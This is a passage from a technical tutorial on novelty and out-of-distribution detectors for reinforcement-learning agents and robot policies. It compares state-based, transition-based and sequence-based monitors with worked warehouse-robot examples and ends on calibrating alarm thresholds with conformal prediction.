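3. In use, compare the pattern of a new image with the set for the class that the network chose.
4. Raise a warning if no pattern in the set is within a Hamming distance of γ, meaning that at most γ neurons differ.

For the warehouse robot, a builder could keep one set for each action.

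With γ = 1, the stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern covers 821 patterns when γ = 2. On handwritten digits, the monitor flagged 7.66% of validation images with γ = 0, and the network had misclassified 10.7% of those. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6%, of which the network had misclassified 31.66%. The warnings became more reliable, but given the network's overall error rate of 1.19%, the share of errors that the monitor caught fell from about 69% to about 16%.

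Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a set of bit patterns. They put its practical limit at around 200 neurons and suggest monitoring only the most influential neurons in larger layers. But Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, ran out of memory on a layer of only 84 neurons with 8 GB available.

On-off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron responds, so outputs of 0.1 and 100 look the same. Henzinger and colleagues propose a monitor that records ranges instead, and it caught the largest share of errors in tests by Guérin and colleagues. For each class, the program groups the layer's outputs on training images into clusters, then stores the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box, and the monitor accepts an image only if its values fall inside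 one of the predicted class's boxes.

In a small example from the paper, two neurons gave the outputs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39) for one class. The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the other. It contains every training point, so the monitor never rejects an image used to build it. It also contains the corner (0.04, 0.39), although no training image produced similar outputs. Using more clusters gives smaller boxes with less empty space, but causes more false alarms.

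Memory use doesn't depend on the length of training. A hundred boxes for a layer of 256 neurons take about 200 kB, and checking a state against them takes at most about 51,000 comparisons.

A box gives only a yes or no answer. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count how many monitored values fall outside each box's ranges and use the lowest count as a score. They group training images by their on-off patterns and record ranges for each group, which combines the two kinds of monitor. The builder can adjust the score's threshold without rebuilding the boxes.

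### Distances from the average and estimates of density

Mahalanobis distance summarises training as a single cloud of points. The program calculates the average training state μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each variable varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. The score for a state x is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose the robot mostly drove straight in training, so the speeds of its two wheels had a correlation of 0.9. If both wheels turn one standard deviation faster than average, D² is about 1. If one wheel turns one standard deviation faster than average and the other one standard deviation slower, D² is 20. The ordinary distance from the mean is the same in both cases.

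The method needs very little memory, storing about 33,000 numbers for 256 variables. But it assumes that the training states form roughly one ellipse. If the robot spent half its time near the dock and half near the bay, the average lies between them and is scored as the most familiar point, even if the robot never went there. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a framework for training shop robots, fits several clouds instead of one and measures the distance to the nearest.

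Kernel density estimation doesn't assume a shape. It places a small bump of width h on every training state and adds them up:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ),

where K_h is the bump and n is the number of training states. A low total counts as unfamiliar. In its basic form, each query takes as long as a full nearest-neighbour search, and the result depends heavily on h. Suppose the states are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each variable, and each bump extends 0.1 in either direction. With a million training states and six variables, about 64 bumps reach a typical point. With 20 variables, the expected number is about 10⁻⁸, so the estimate is 0 almost everywhere. Wider bumps would fill the gaps but would also cover states that really are unfamiliar.

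*Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* avoids the search by treating the features of a state as independent. It estimates the probability of each feature from counts and combines the results, which gives reasonable scores after very little training. But the test can classify new combinations of common features as familiar, such as the two crates that together block an aisle.

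A density estimate can also be turned into a pseudo-count, an estimate of how many times the agent has visited a state or others like it. If the agent has visited a state n times in N steps, its share is ρ = n/N. After one more visit, its share is ρ′ = (n + 1)/(N + 1). Solving for n gives:

n = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The program takes ρ from a density model, trains the model on the state once and takes ρ′ from the updated model. If the probability rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10. Because the density model generalises, the count can be well above 0 for a state that the agent never visited. The count also depends on how fast the model learns, since a model that learns slowly changes little after one update and gives a high count. A monitor has to discard the update after each query, or repeated testing would gradually make a state familiar.

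### Foreign inputs with high density

Neural density models can handle images but can fail badly as familiarity tests. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

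This can happen even when the model is exactly right. Suppose again that training inputs follow the standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and that foreign inputs have the same centre but half the standard deviation. The foreign inputs lie closer to the centre, so their log-density is 37.5 higher on average. A typical foreign input therefore has a density about 10¹⁶ times that of a typical training input.

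The pixels of the house-number images also vary less than those of CIFAR-10. A warehouse robot could have the same problem if its camera were pressed against a blank wall or covered by a plastic bag. Each pixel in a smooth grey image is easy to predict from its neighbours, so a density model may assign the image a very high density even though the robot can see nothing. The rule that accepts only densities close to the average would catch this case, but not foreign inputs whose density happens to be average.

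### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to compress inputs and restore them. The encoder f turns a state into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder g tries to rebuild the state from that list. After training on visited states, the novelty score is the reconstruction error:

‖x − g(f(x))‖².

The autoencoder is meant to learn to compress only the kinds of state it trained on, so it should rebuild other states poorly. Each check takes one pass through both networks, and memory use doesn't grow with the length of training. But Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs accurately.

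For example, suppose the robot always drove straight in training, at up to 2 metres per second, so both wheels always had the same speed. A linear autoencoder can compress the two speeds into one number and restore them perfectly. If the robot now drives straight at 20 metres per second, the reconstruction error is still 0, because the autoencoder has learned that the speeds are equal but not how high they can be. It would detect a turn, since the wheels then have different speeds.

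Similarly, an autoencoder for images may learn to copy edges and patches of colour, which are enough to rebuild many unseen scenes. Stronger compression makes unseen scenes harder to rebuild, but also increases the error on detailed training images. Also testing whether the compressed list is familiar, for example with a Mahalanobis distance, can reduce the problem. At 20 metres per second, the single number in the middle would be far outside its range.

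### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) judges familiarity by how well a network has learned an arbitrary task on the visited states. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed it to reward agents for reaching new states in video games. It works as follows:

1. Create a target network with random weights and never train it. It converts each state x into a list of numbers f(x) that have no particular meaning.
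2. Create a predictor network with different random weights, and train it on the visited states to produce the same numbers as the target.
3. Score a state by the remaining difference between the predictor's output f̂(x) and the target's: ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor trains only on visited states, so its error should be low there and higher elsewhere. Burda and colleagues checked this by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with different numbers of images of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of that digit had lower error on new images of it. The error therefore behaves somewhat like a visit count that extends to similar states.

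The random target avoids a weakness of methods that score states by how badly a network predicts the next observation. Static on a television screen is impossible to predict, so such a method would always give it a high score, and an agent seeking novelty might stay in front of the screen. In RND, the correct output depends only on the current state, and a large enough predictor can in principle learn it. A high error therefore suggests that the predictor has had too little training on similar states, although imperfect training can also cause it.

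*Random Expert Distillation* (2019) interprets RND as a way to approximate the support of the training data. RND needs a modest amount of memory, which stays the same however long training lasts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robotics version in which the target network has four layers and the predictor has six. Excluding their first and last layers, the two networks have about 31 million weights, or 126 MB at four bytes each.

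#### When the predictor learns too much

Burda and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently good training method might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, which would make the error 0 everywhere. They reply that this didn't happen with ordinary training on the digits.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses simplified networks, including a linear case in which both networks only multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Training on visited states corrects the predictor's weights only in the directions in which those states vary. In all other directions, the random difference between the two networks remains. With the paper's choice of random weights, the expected error for a state y is 2‖y⊥‖², where y⊥ is the part of y outside the directions covered in training.

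So linear RND misses the same kind of unfamiliar state as the linear autoencoder. If the wheels always had equal speeds in training, linear RND detects a turn but not a straight run at ten times the usual speed. Multilayer ReLU networks behave in a more complicated way, but they can also extend what they learned to inputs outside the training range.

This matters more for a monitor than for exploration. During exploration, the predictor keeps learning, and the agent only needs somewhat larger rewards in newer states. Missing one new state only slows exploration. A monitor starts work after the predictor has trained on millions of states, and it has to compare the predictor's error with a fixed threshold. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists a fading signal as one of RND's serious drawbacks, because the predictor gradually adapts so well that the errors disappear.

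#### The sine variant

In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) found this problem when they used RND after training. They trained an agent for 20 million steps on the video game Breakout with a black background, then tested it on seven background shades from black (0) to dark grey (90, where white is 255). With ordinary RND, the average errors for black and the darkest greys overlapped too much to tell those shades apart. Selby and Staley suspected that the predictor was extrapolating too well.

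Their remedy is to change the target's output from p to:

sin(βp),

where β is a number the builder chooses. The sine makes the target go up and down as the input changes, so matching it on visited states reveals less about its value elsewhere. Suppose a slightly lighter background changes p from 1.0 to 1.5. With β = 1, the target's output changes only from 0.84 to 1.00. With β = 3, it changes from 0.14 to −0.98, and a predictor that trained only on the black background is likely to miss such a large change.

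A larger β also makes the visited states harder to learn. If β is too large, the predictor's error is high for visited and unvisited states alike, so the score can't tell them apart. Selby and Staley tried eight values from 1 to 10, and β = 3 gave the best separation. With that value, the monitor clearly detected every grey except the darkest, which it detected in one example but not reliably.

They chose β using the same background changes they tested on, and they acknowledge that real changes may be impossible to predict. A builder could choose β more fairly by withholding part of the training record, such as every state with a crate in one particular aisle, then picking the β that most clearly separates the withheld states from new examples of the kinds that were kept. That β may still be wrong for other changes, so the builder should repeat the process, withholding a different group of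 states each time.

In RND, Burda and colleagues rescale each input variable to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then limit it to between −5 and 5. A faulty sensor reading 50 standard deviations from the average would therefore produce the same input as a reading 5 standard deviations away in the same direction. A monitor that uses RND should flag any reading beyond the limit before the limit is applied.

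Selby and Staley also train their predictor alongside the agent, on features from the agent's own image-processing layers. These layers change during training, so the predictor is trained on early states only as the early network encoded them. It would be safer to freeze the policy first, run the stored states through it again and train the predictor on the new features.

Researchers disagree about how well RND detects unfamiliar actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that it couldn't reliably tell recorded state-action pairs from altered ones. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) later repeated their main experiment, with random actions and with recorded actions plus noise, and concluded that RND can tell the two apart well enough.

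### Disagreement among value networks

Many agents have a value network, which estimates the total future reward from a state or action. A builder can train K of them with different starting weights and different samples of the training record, then use their disagreement as a novelty score:

u(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²,

where Qₖ is the estimate of network k and Q̄ is the average estimate. If five networks estimate 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, the score is 0.02. If they estimate 3, 7, 8, 12 and 15, it is 17.2. The reasoning is the same as for IxDRL's models, which should disagree most where experience was thin.

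Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. Mittag and colleagues use the same formula for networks that predict the next state, and caution that disagreement is only a proxy for uncertainty, not a probability. Networks that share a mistake may agree in an unfamiliar state. The score also depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward quadruples the score, so the builder has to choose a new threshold.

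One way to keep the networks' outputs different in unvisited states is to add a different fixed random network to each one. Training makes each sum fit the data in visited states, while the random parts still differ elsewhere. Burda and colleagues show that RND is closely related. If the correct answer is always 0, each network has to learn to cancel its random part, which is the same task as copying a random target. Each number in RND's output then acts like one member of the group.

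RND therefore usually takes less computation for a familiarity test. Value networks are a better choice if the agent already has several of them, or if the builder cares mainly about states where the future reward is uncertain. They may miss a new state that would lead to about the same reward as familiar ones.

### Changes that the features leave out

Several of these methods use the policy network's internal features instead of the raw state. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* argues that this makes the score more relevant, because training shapes the features to emphasise what matters for control and compress the rest. A new poster on the wall then causes fewer alarms, while a change that affects the robot's actions should still trigger one.

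But during training the network learned what to ignore. If the loading bay never moved, the policy could do well without recording the bay's position. When the company moves the bay, the features may hardly change, and a monitor that uses them would classify the new state as familiar. If two states produce identical features, no distance, density or RND score based on those features can tell the states apart.

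Yahiaoui and colleagues found that monitoring earlier layers, which retain more of the raw image, helped to detect changes in general appearance but not new objects that looked much like the old ones. On a classifier with 100 classes, they compared a monitor on the layer just before the output with one that also covered three earlier layers in each block of the network. Adding the earlier layers raised the chance of scoring a random foreign image above a random ordinary one from 83% to 90% for very different images, such as house numbers and textures. For images of everyday objects similar to those in training, the chance fell from 80% to 77%.

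Monitoring the raw state as well is sensible whenever the builder can list its important parts. Checking the state against a small table of the bay's position and the crates' cells would reveal the moved bay immediately, however the policy network processes it.

### Choosing a method

The size and type of the state rule out most of the options.

| State | Method to try first | Memory | Error to expect |
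|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, with up to about 100 billion possible states | One bit for each possible state | 0.9 GB for the warehouse with five crates | Flags harmless new states |
| Discrete, with too many possible states to number | Bloom filter | 1.2 GB per billion visited states | Passes about 1% of new states and flags harmless ones |
| Up to about ten continuous variables | Nearest neighbours, on a thinned record | 4 bytes per variable for each stored state | Accepts small changes that matter |
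| Tens of variables that form a few clusters | Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster | Usually under 1 MB | Accepts gaps inside a cluster |
| Camera images | Boxes on several layers, or RND with a sine target | From under 1 MB to hundreds of MB | Accepts changes that the features leave out |

Within each row, the choice depends on which error is worse. If a missed new state could injure someone, the builder should prefer a small tolerance, small boxes and a Bloom filter with an error rate of 0.1% or less. It also helps to run two different monitors and stop when either raises an alarm. If each flags 1% of ordinary states, together they flag at most 2%. If stopping is disruptive and mistakes do little harm, the builder can have the robot stop only when both raise an alarm, but then it will miss every new state that either monitor misses.

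The warehouse robot can easily keep an exact record of the crate arrangements it has visited. The record will trigger too many alarms to stop the robot each time, because most new arrangements are harmless. Tolerating differences in crates far from the route would remove many of these alarms, but the cells on the route and in the doorway should still have to match exactly. A separate monitor can check the camera images for things the list of crates omits, such as a person or a covered lens.

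## Building the test from transitions and sequences

Suppose a motor in the warehouse robot fails mid-aisle. The policy keeps choosing "east", but the robot stays where it is. It has been in that cell thousands of times with the crates in the same places, so an exact record, a nearest-neighbour test and a density model all classify the situation as familiar. Strictly, the motor's condition is part of the state, but the robot has no sensor for it. Staying in place after choosing "east" is a new transition, however, because in training "east" always moved the robot one cell when the way was clear.

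Late observations have a similar effect. If the robot's position readings arrive three steps late, each is still a position the robot often visits. On a straight aisle, even the transitions look normal once the delay has set in, because the late readings advance one cell per step. The mismatch appears at a corner, where the policy chooses "north" and the next readings still show the robot moving east. Mittag and colleagues point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a test can detect the delay only if it compares a late observation with the action or with earlier observations. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports later experiments on LunarLander, in which three tests of single states did no better than guessing on late observations.

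Transitions can also look normal when the states are new. Suppose a worker switches the robot off, carries it to a second hall where it never trained, and switches it on again. The floor is the same kind, so "east" still moves the robot one cell, and a model that predicts its movements makes no unusual errors. A test of single states would detect the new hall immediately, provided the state description includes the robot's location. The builder needs both kinds of test to catch both the failed motor and the move to a new hall.

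A fault can eventually show up in single states too, because it often pushes the agent into unusual ones. When Mittag and colleagues made LunarLander's engine control stick, a density test on single states ranked best of eight detectors, but it raised the alarm an average of about 45 steps after the fault.

### Predicting the next state

The most direct way to test a transition is to predict what should happen next and measure the error. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), Danesh and Fern did this with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run so far from one step to the next. The novelty score is the distance between the actual observation and the distribution the network predicted.

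Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a method that needs only the latest transition. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) works as follows:

1. Train M networks, each on a different random sample of the training transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a spread for every variable in the next state.
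2. In use, after each step, draw K possible next states from each network's prediction.
3. Calculate the squared distance from each draw to the state that actually followed, and keep the smallest.

The score is therefore:

z = minₘ,ₖ ‖s′ − ŝ′ₘ,ₖ‖²,

where s′ is the state that followed and ŝ′ₘ,ₖ is draw k from network m. A step gets a low score if even one draw lands close to what happened.

For example, suppose the robot measures its position in metres, using (east, north) coordinates. It is at (3.00, 5.00) and the policy chooses "east", which normally moves it 1 metre. Two networks each produce three draws. If the robot is working normally, it arrives at (4.01, 5.00). If its left wheel is stuck, it swerves to (3.40, 5.20).

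| Draw | Squared distance from (4.01, 5.00), normal | Squared distance from (3.40, 5.20), wheel stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1: (4.02, 5.01) | 0.0002 | 0.4205 |
| Network 1: (3.97, 4.99) | 0.0017 | 0.3690 |
| Network 1: (4.05, 5.00) | 0.0016 | 0.4625 |
| Network 2: (3.99, 5.02) | 0.0008 | 0.3805 |
| Network 2: (4.03, 4.98) | 0.0008 | 0.4453 |
| Network 2: (3.96, 5.01) | 0.0026 | 0.3497 |
| **Score (smallest)** | **0.0002** | **0.3497** |

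The fault makes the score about 1,750 times as large after a single step, so almost any sensible threshold would catch it.

The method is much less sensitive to small faults. If a worn motor moves the robot 0.97 metres instead of 1, it arrives at (3.97, 5.00), which is so close to one of the draws that the score is 0.0001, lower than on the normal day. The robot falls 60 centimetres short over 20 steps, but each prediction starts from the robot's actual position, so the prediction errors don't accumulate.

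PEDM can also give high scores to familiar steps. Suppose that on a slick patch of floor the robot slides 2 metres instead of 1 on one pass in 50. A network that outputs one mean and one spread would learn a mean of 1.02 metres and a standard deviation of 0.14. A 2-metre slide is then seven standard deviations from the mean, so hardly any draw from the network comes near it, although the robot slid that far many times in training. A network that can predict several separate outcomes would handle the patch better.

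The action that goes into the model must be the one the policy chose. If the builder instead uses a log of what the motors actually did, the test will miss a stuck motor, because the log will show no movement and staying still is what should follow from that. The builder should also rescale the variables, or a position in millimetres will count for far more than an angle in radians.

The same networks may also help with the carried robot. Before the robot moves, the builder can measure how much the networks' predictions disagree, as IxDRL does. But if "east" adds 1 metre everywhere, the networks may learn that rule so well that their predictions agree in the new hall too.

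### Rebuilding the next state

Prashant and colleagues, who flag a step when the new state probably differs from the expected one, state this rule as a formula. If the policy Π acts in state s₁ and state s₂ follows, the transition is out of distribution when:

P(E[s | s₁, Π(s₁)] ≠ s₂) > δ,

where E is the expected next state according to the training transitions and δ is the tolerance.

Taken literally, the condition is almost always true for continuous states, since a measured position hardly ever equals its expected value exactly. The detector therefore replaces the probability with an error from a conditional variational autoencoder, a relative of the autoencoders that compress and rebuild single states. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a range of possible codes, described by a mean and a spread. "Conditional" means that the encoder and decoder also receive extra information,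 here the previous state s₁. The network learns to compress and rebuild s₂ given s₁, and it should do this well only for transitions that were common in training.

Prashant and colleagues train five such networks on transitions from the finished policy, then record their errors on further transitions from the training environment. In use, each network rebuilds the latest state, and the detector raises an alarm only if all five errors exceed a threshold. The threshold is taken from the recorded errors and comes with a statistical guarantee. Requiring all five to agree reduces false alarms. Adding more networks would reduce them further, but each addition would help less and slow the checks.

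Unlike PEDM, these networks don't receive the action. This works while the policy always chooses the same action in the same state, but the networks go out of date whenever the policy is retrained. They also receive s₂, in compressed form. A network whose compressed code is too large could learn to copy s₂ regardless of what came before it, and would then reconstruct an impossible transition as well as a normal one. A model that predicts s₂ without receiving it as input doesn't have this weakness.

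The test needs only one transition to give an answer. In another version, the network reconstructs the state two steps after s₁. Prashant and colleagues report that this version is more accurate but takes longer to detect a change. The delay is worthwhile for a robot that reads its sensors so often that consecutive readings hardly differ.

### Faults that build up over many steps

The worn motor shows why a builder might want to examine longer sequences. A classic remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. In the one-sided form that Mittag and colleagues give, the monitor keeps a running total:

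gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the latest error, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance. Let eₜ be the distance by which the robot falls short of 1 metre, with ν = 0 and k = 0.01. With a healthy motor, the errors average 0, and the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards 0. With the worn motor, the total grows by about 0.02 per step and reaches 0.2 after about ten steps. The errors must keep their sign for this to work, so that occasional overshoots cancel shortfalls.

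Some sensor faults are hard to see in single steps for a related reason. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a smudge on a lens causes a series of similar errors, whereas most earlier tests added fresh random noise at every step. The paper models such lasting errors as:

Yₜ = 0.95Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the error in a reading at step t and εₜ is new random noise. If the new noise is typically 1 centimetre, the error in the robot's position grows to about 3.2 centimetres but changes by only about 1 centimetre between readings. Independent errors of the same size would change by about 4.5 centimetres. A model that predicts each reading from the previous one responds mainly to the change, so it registers less than a quarter of what independent noise would cause.

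The paper's own detector, DEXTER, therefore looks for patterns in a window of recent observations:

1. Treat each state variable as a separate series and cut the training record into short windows.
2. Describe each window by 794 features, such as its lowest and highest values, its number of peaks and how closely each value resembles the one a few steps earlier.
3. For each variable, train an isolation forest on the features. This is a collection of random trees, each of which keeps splitting the windows at a randomly chosen value of a randomly chosen feature. An odd window ends up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high novelty score.
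4. In use, score the latest window for each variable and average the scores.

An extended version, DEXTER+C, adds up evidence from successive scores in the same spirit as CUSUM.

DEXTER's features don't have to be chosen for a particular fault, but its design has two weaknesses. First, averaging the scores across variables can hide a fault in a single sensor. If the score of one of 12 variables doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the average rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. Taking the highest score would avoid this but cause more false alarms. Second, DEXTER examines each variable separately and leaves out the actions. A delayed series has almost the same features as the original, which probably explains why DEXTER was also close to guessing on delayed observations in LunarLander.

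Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace the 794 features with two. One is the average of the values in the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

k = c · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier value, and c and σ are settings. The window covers ten steps, and the rest of the method is the same as in DEXTER.

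Suppose the robot normally drives at a steady 1 metre per second. With c = 1.5 and σ² = 5, a normal window has an average of 1 and a similarity of 1.5. If the robot starts alternating between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, the average is still 1 but the similarity falls to about 0.55. If it drives at a steady 1.2 metres per second, the similarity stays at 1.5 but the average rises to 1.2.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation than DEXTER, with training taking about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. In tests with lasting sensor noise, they also report an average gain of about 5 percentage points in "accuracy", meaning the chance of scoring a random anomalous case above a random normal one. On a simulated arm with altered actions or body mass, DEEDEE was usually somewhat worse than DEXTER, and PEDM was far better at detecting severe changes to the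 actions.

Neither statistic depends on the order of the earlier values, so shuffling a window's first nine readings doesn't change its score. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why two such features detect errors that persist over time, or whether DEEDEE mostly detects added noise. Choosing σ also took 100 extra episodes, a step DEXTER doesn't need.

### Forward and backward models

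A large prediction error may mean only that a step is hard to predict. When the robot bumps a crate at an angle, even a good model can't predict exactly where the two will end up. Mittag and colleagues tried to correct for this in their detector, ACTI, with a second network that runs the step backwards. The forward network predicts the change from s to s′, given the action. The backward network receives s′ and the action and estimates the change back to s. Both errors become log-likelihoods, which are high when a prediction was close and low when it was far off, and ACTI takes the difference:

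i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a),

where q_f comes from the forward network and q_r from the backward one. If the bump is equally hard to work out in both directions, both terms fall by the same amount and the difference stays the same.

A fault may push the difference up or down, so ACTI measures how far it is from normal in either direction:

z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t),

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and the standard deviation of i at step t of normal runs. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

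The backward network did not clearly help. A forward-only version with the same calibration and averaging separated faulty from normal steps about as well and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that comparing each step with the same step of normal runs may already correct for much of the difficulty. The two networks also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the backward network to add information.

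Averaging over 20 steps helped more than any other part they tested. In normal operation, if i follows a bell curve, z averages about 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose a mild fault raises the average to 1.4. On a single step, that is a rise of one standard deviation, which is too common to justify an alarm. An average of 20 independent values has a standard deviation of only about 0.13, so the same rise is about 4.5 standard deviations. Successive errors are seldom fully independent, so the real benefit is smaller. Averaging also delays the alarm, because a new fault affects only one of the 20 values at first. For faults of medium strength, the wait grew from about two steps to about six.

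Calibration by step number assumes that step 50 of one run resembles step 50 of another. This is reasonable for a simulated walker that always starts the same way. But after 50 steps, the warehouse robot could be in the middle of an aisle on one run and pushing a crate on another. Its builder could calibrate by location or current activity instead.

### A bound instead of a threshold

All these scores need a threshold. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that doesn't. It works for agents that already have a world model, a network that learns how the environment behaves so that the agent can practise in simulation. The agent used in the paper, DreamerV2, keeps a summary h of its history and receives an image x. Its world model can form a compact description z of the current situation from both h and x, or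 predict z from h alone.

The test compares these versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is 0 when they are identical. Let p be the model's distribution over z given both the history and the image. The situation counts as familiar if:

KL(p, history only) ≤ KL(p, neither) − KL(p, image only).

"Neither" and "image only" are the model's outputs when a row of zeros replaces the history. Moving the last term to the left shows that the error from ignoring the image plus the error from ignoring the history should be no greater than the error from ignoring both.

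Suppose the agent turns a key in a door and the model predicts from the history that the door will open. If it does, the three divergences might be 0.5 for history only, 1 for image only and 6 for neither. The first two add up to 1.5, well below 6. If the door stays shut, the history is misleading and its divergence might jump to 7. The sum is then 8, which is above 6, so the test flags the situation as new.

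Zollicoffer and colleagues used a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. Some of the changes they made to this world were invisible, such as a door that no longer opens or a key too heavy to lift, and others altered how the grid looked. The test can give a result after every observation, but it can't detect a broken door until the agent tries to open it. It takes little extra computation, since the agent already calculates two of the four distributions and the distribution for "neither" never changes.

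The test has no threshold to set, which is convenient when the builder has no examples of what might go wrong, but it also means the builder can't trade false alarms against missed detections. Familiar situations satisfy the inequality because of how the model learns, not because probability theory requires it, and early in training the test flags everything as new.

### Stalled progress inside a robot policy

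Some recent robot policies start from a large model trained on images and text, which engineers then train further to output movements. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the internal values of one such policy, π0.5, indicate how far the robot has got with its task. They defined progress as the share of the run remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, estimated this share quite accurately.

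Their detector compares the probe's reading τ with the schedule:

V(t) = τ − (1 − t/T),

where t is the time so far and T is the average time for the task. It raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold δ. Suppose a task normally takes 40 seconds and the robot gets stuck after 10. The probe's reading stays at 0.75 while the schedule moves on. With δ = 0.2, the alarm comes at 18 seconds, 8 seconds after the robot got stuck. In general, a robot that was on schedule has to be stuck for δ × T before the alarm sounds, so the wait is longer for longer tasks.

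The builder needs access to the network's internal values and an average time for each task, but no examples of unfamiliar situations. In simulation, the detector identified runs with blurred, noisy, discoloured or partly blocked images well. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it only on this family of models and not on a physical robot.

Unfamiliar states often stall progress, but progress can also stall in familiar ones. A robot that waits for a person to pass falls behind schedule even in a familiar aisle. A robot can also make steady progress towards the wrong goal, like the agent that ran past the coin. The probe would probably miss this. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction from one fruit to another, the probe's reading hardly changed, which suggests that it relied on the images rather than the words. They trained another probe that did respond to the instruction, but it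 measured progress much less accurately.

### What each detector needs and how soon it can answer

| Detector | Needed at run time | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Previous state, chosen action, new state and several networks | After one step |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | Previous and new state, five networks and an unchanged policy | After one step, or two in the slower version |
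| DEXTER | A window of recent states and 794 features per variable | When the window is full (ten steps in the comparison with DEEDEE) |
| DEEDEE | The last ten states and two features per variable | After ten steps |
| Forward-only ACTI | The latest transition, the step number, one network and up to 19 earlier scores | After one step, but mild faults take longer |
| World-model bound | The agent's own world model and the current image | After one observation |
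| Progress probe | The policy's internal values and the average task time | About δ × T after progress stops |

Computing time can also rule out a detector. In measurements by Mittag and colleagues, ACTI took about 2 microseconds per transition, PEDM about 220 and DEXTER about 18,000. A robot that chooses an action 100 times a second has 10,000 microseconds for each action, so it couldn't run that version of DEXTER at every step.

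Mittag and colleagues also tried averaging ACTI's score with a test of how unusual the current state and action were, but this didn't improve the results and delayed the alarm by about five steps. None of the four faults they tested moved the agent to a new place where everything worked as usual, so the result doesn't show that a transition test can replace a state test. For the warehouse robot, it seems better to keep the two alarms separate. An average can hide a strong signal from one test when the other's score is normal. Separate alarms also show the operator whether the robot is somewhere new or no longer moves as it should. If it is only in a new hall, it can still drive back the way it came, which it couldn't do with a failed motor.

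## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring the detector

To turn a novelty score into a familiarity test, the builder must pick a threshold. A common method is to run the finished agent in its training environment, record the score at every step, and use the 95th percentile, the value that 5% of the scores exceed. In their study of ACTI, Mittag and colleagues set thresholds this way for all but one of fifteen detectors. On new normal runs, those detectors raised an alarm on about 5% of steps, as intended.

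With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a normal episode of 500 steps contains about 25 false alarms. If alarms were independent, the chance of an episode without any would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 billion. In practice, false alarms tend to come in bursts because successive scores are similar, so some episodes would have none, but a robot that stopped at every burst would still stop far too often.

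### One threshold for a whole episode

The repair is to calibrate on episodes instead of steps:

1. Freeze the policy and run it for 99 fresh episodes under normal conditions.
2. Keep only the highest score from each episode.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. In use, raise an alarm when the score exceeds it.

A new episode of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of containing any false alarm. It contains one only if its highest score exceeds the threshold. When that score is ranked with the other 99 from lowest to highest, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which happens 5 times in 100.

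Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use it for a robot monitor and give the general rule. With M calibration episodes and a permitted false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where:

k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

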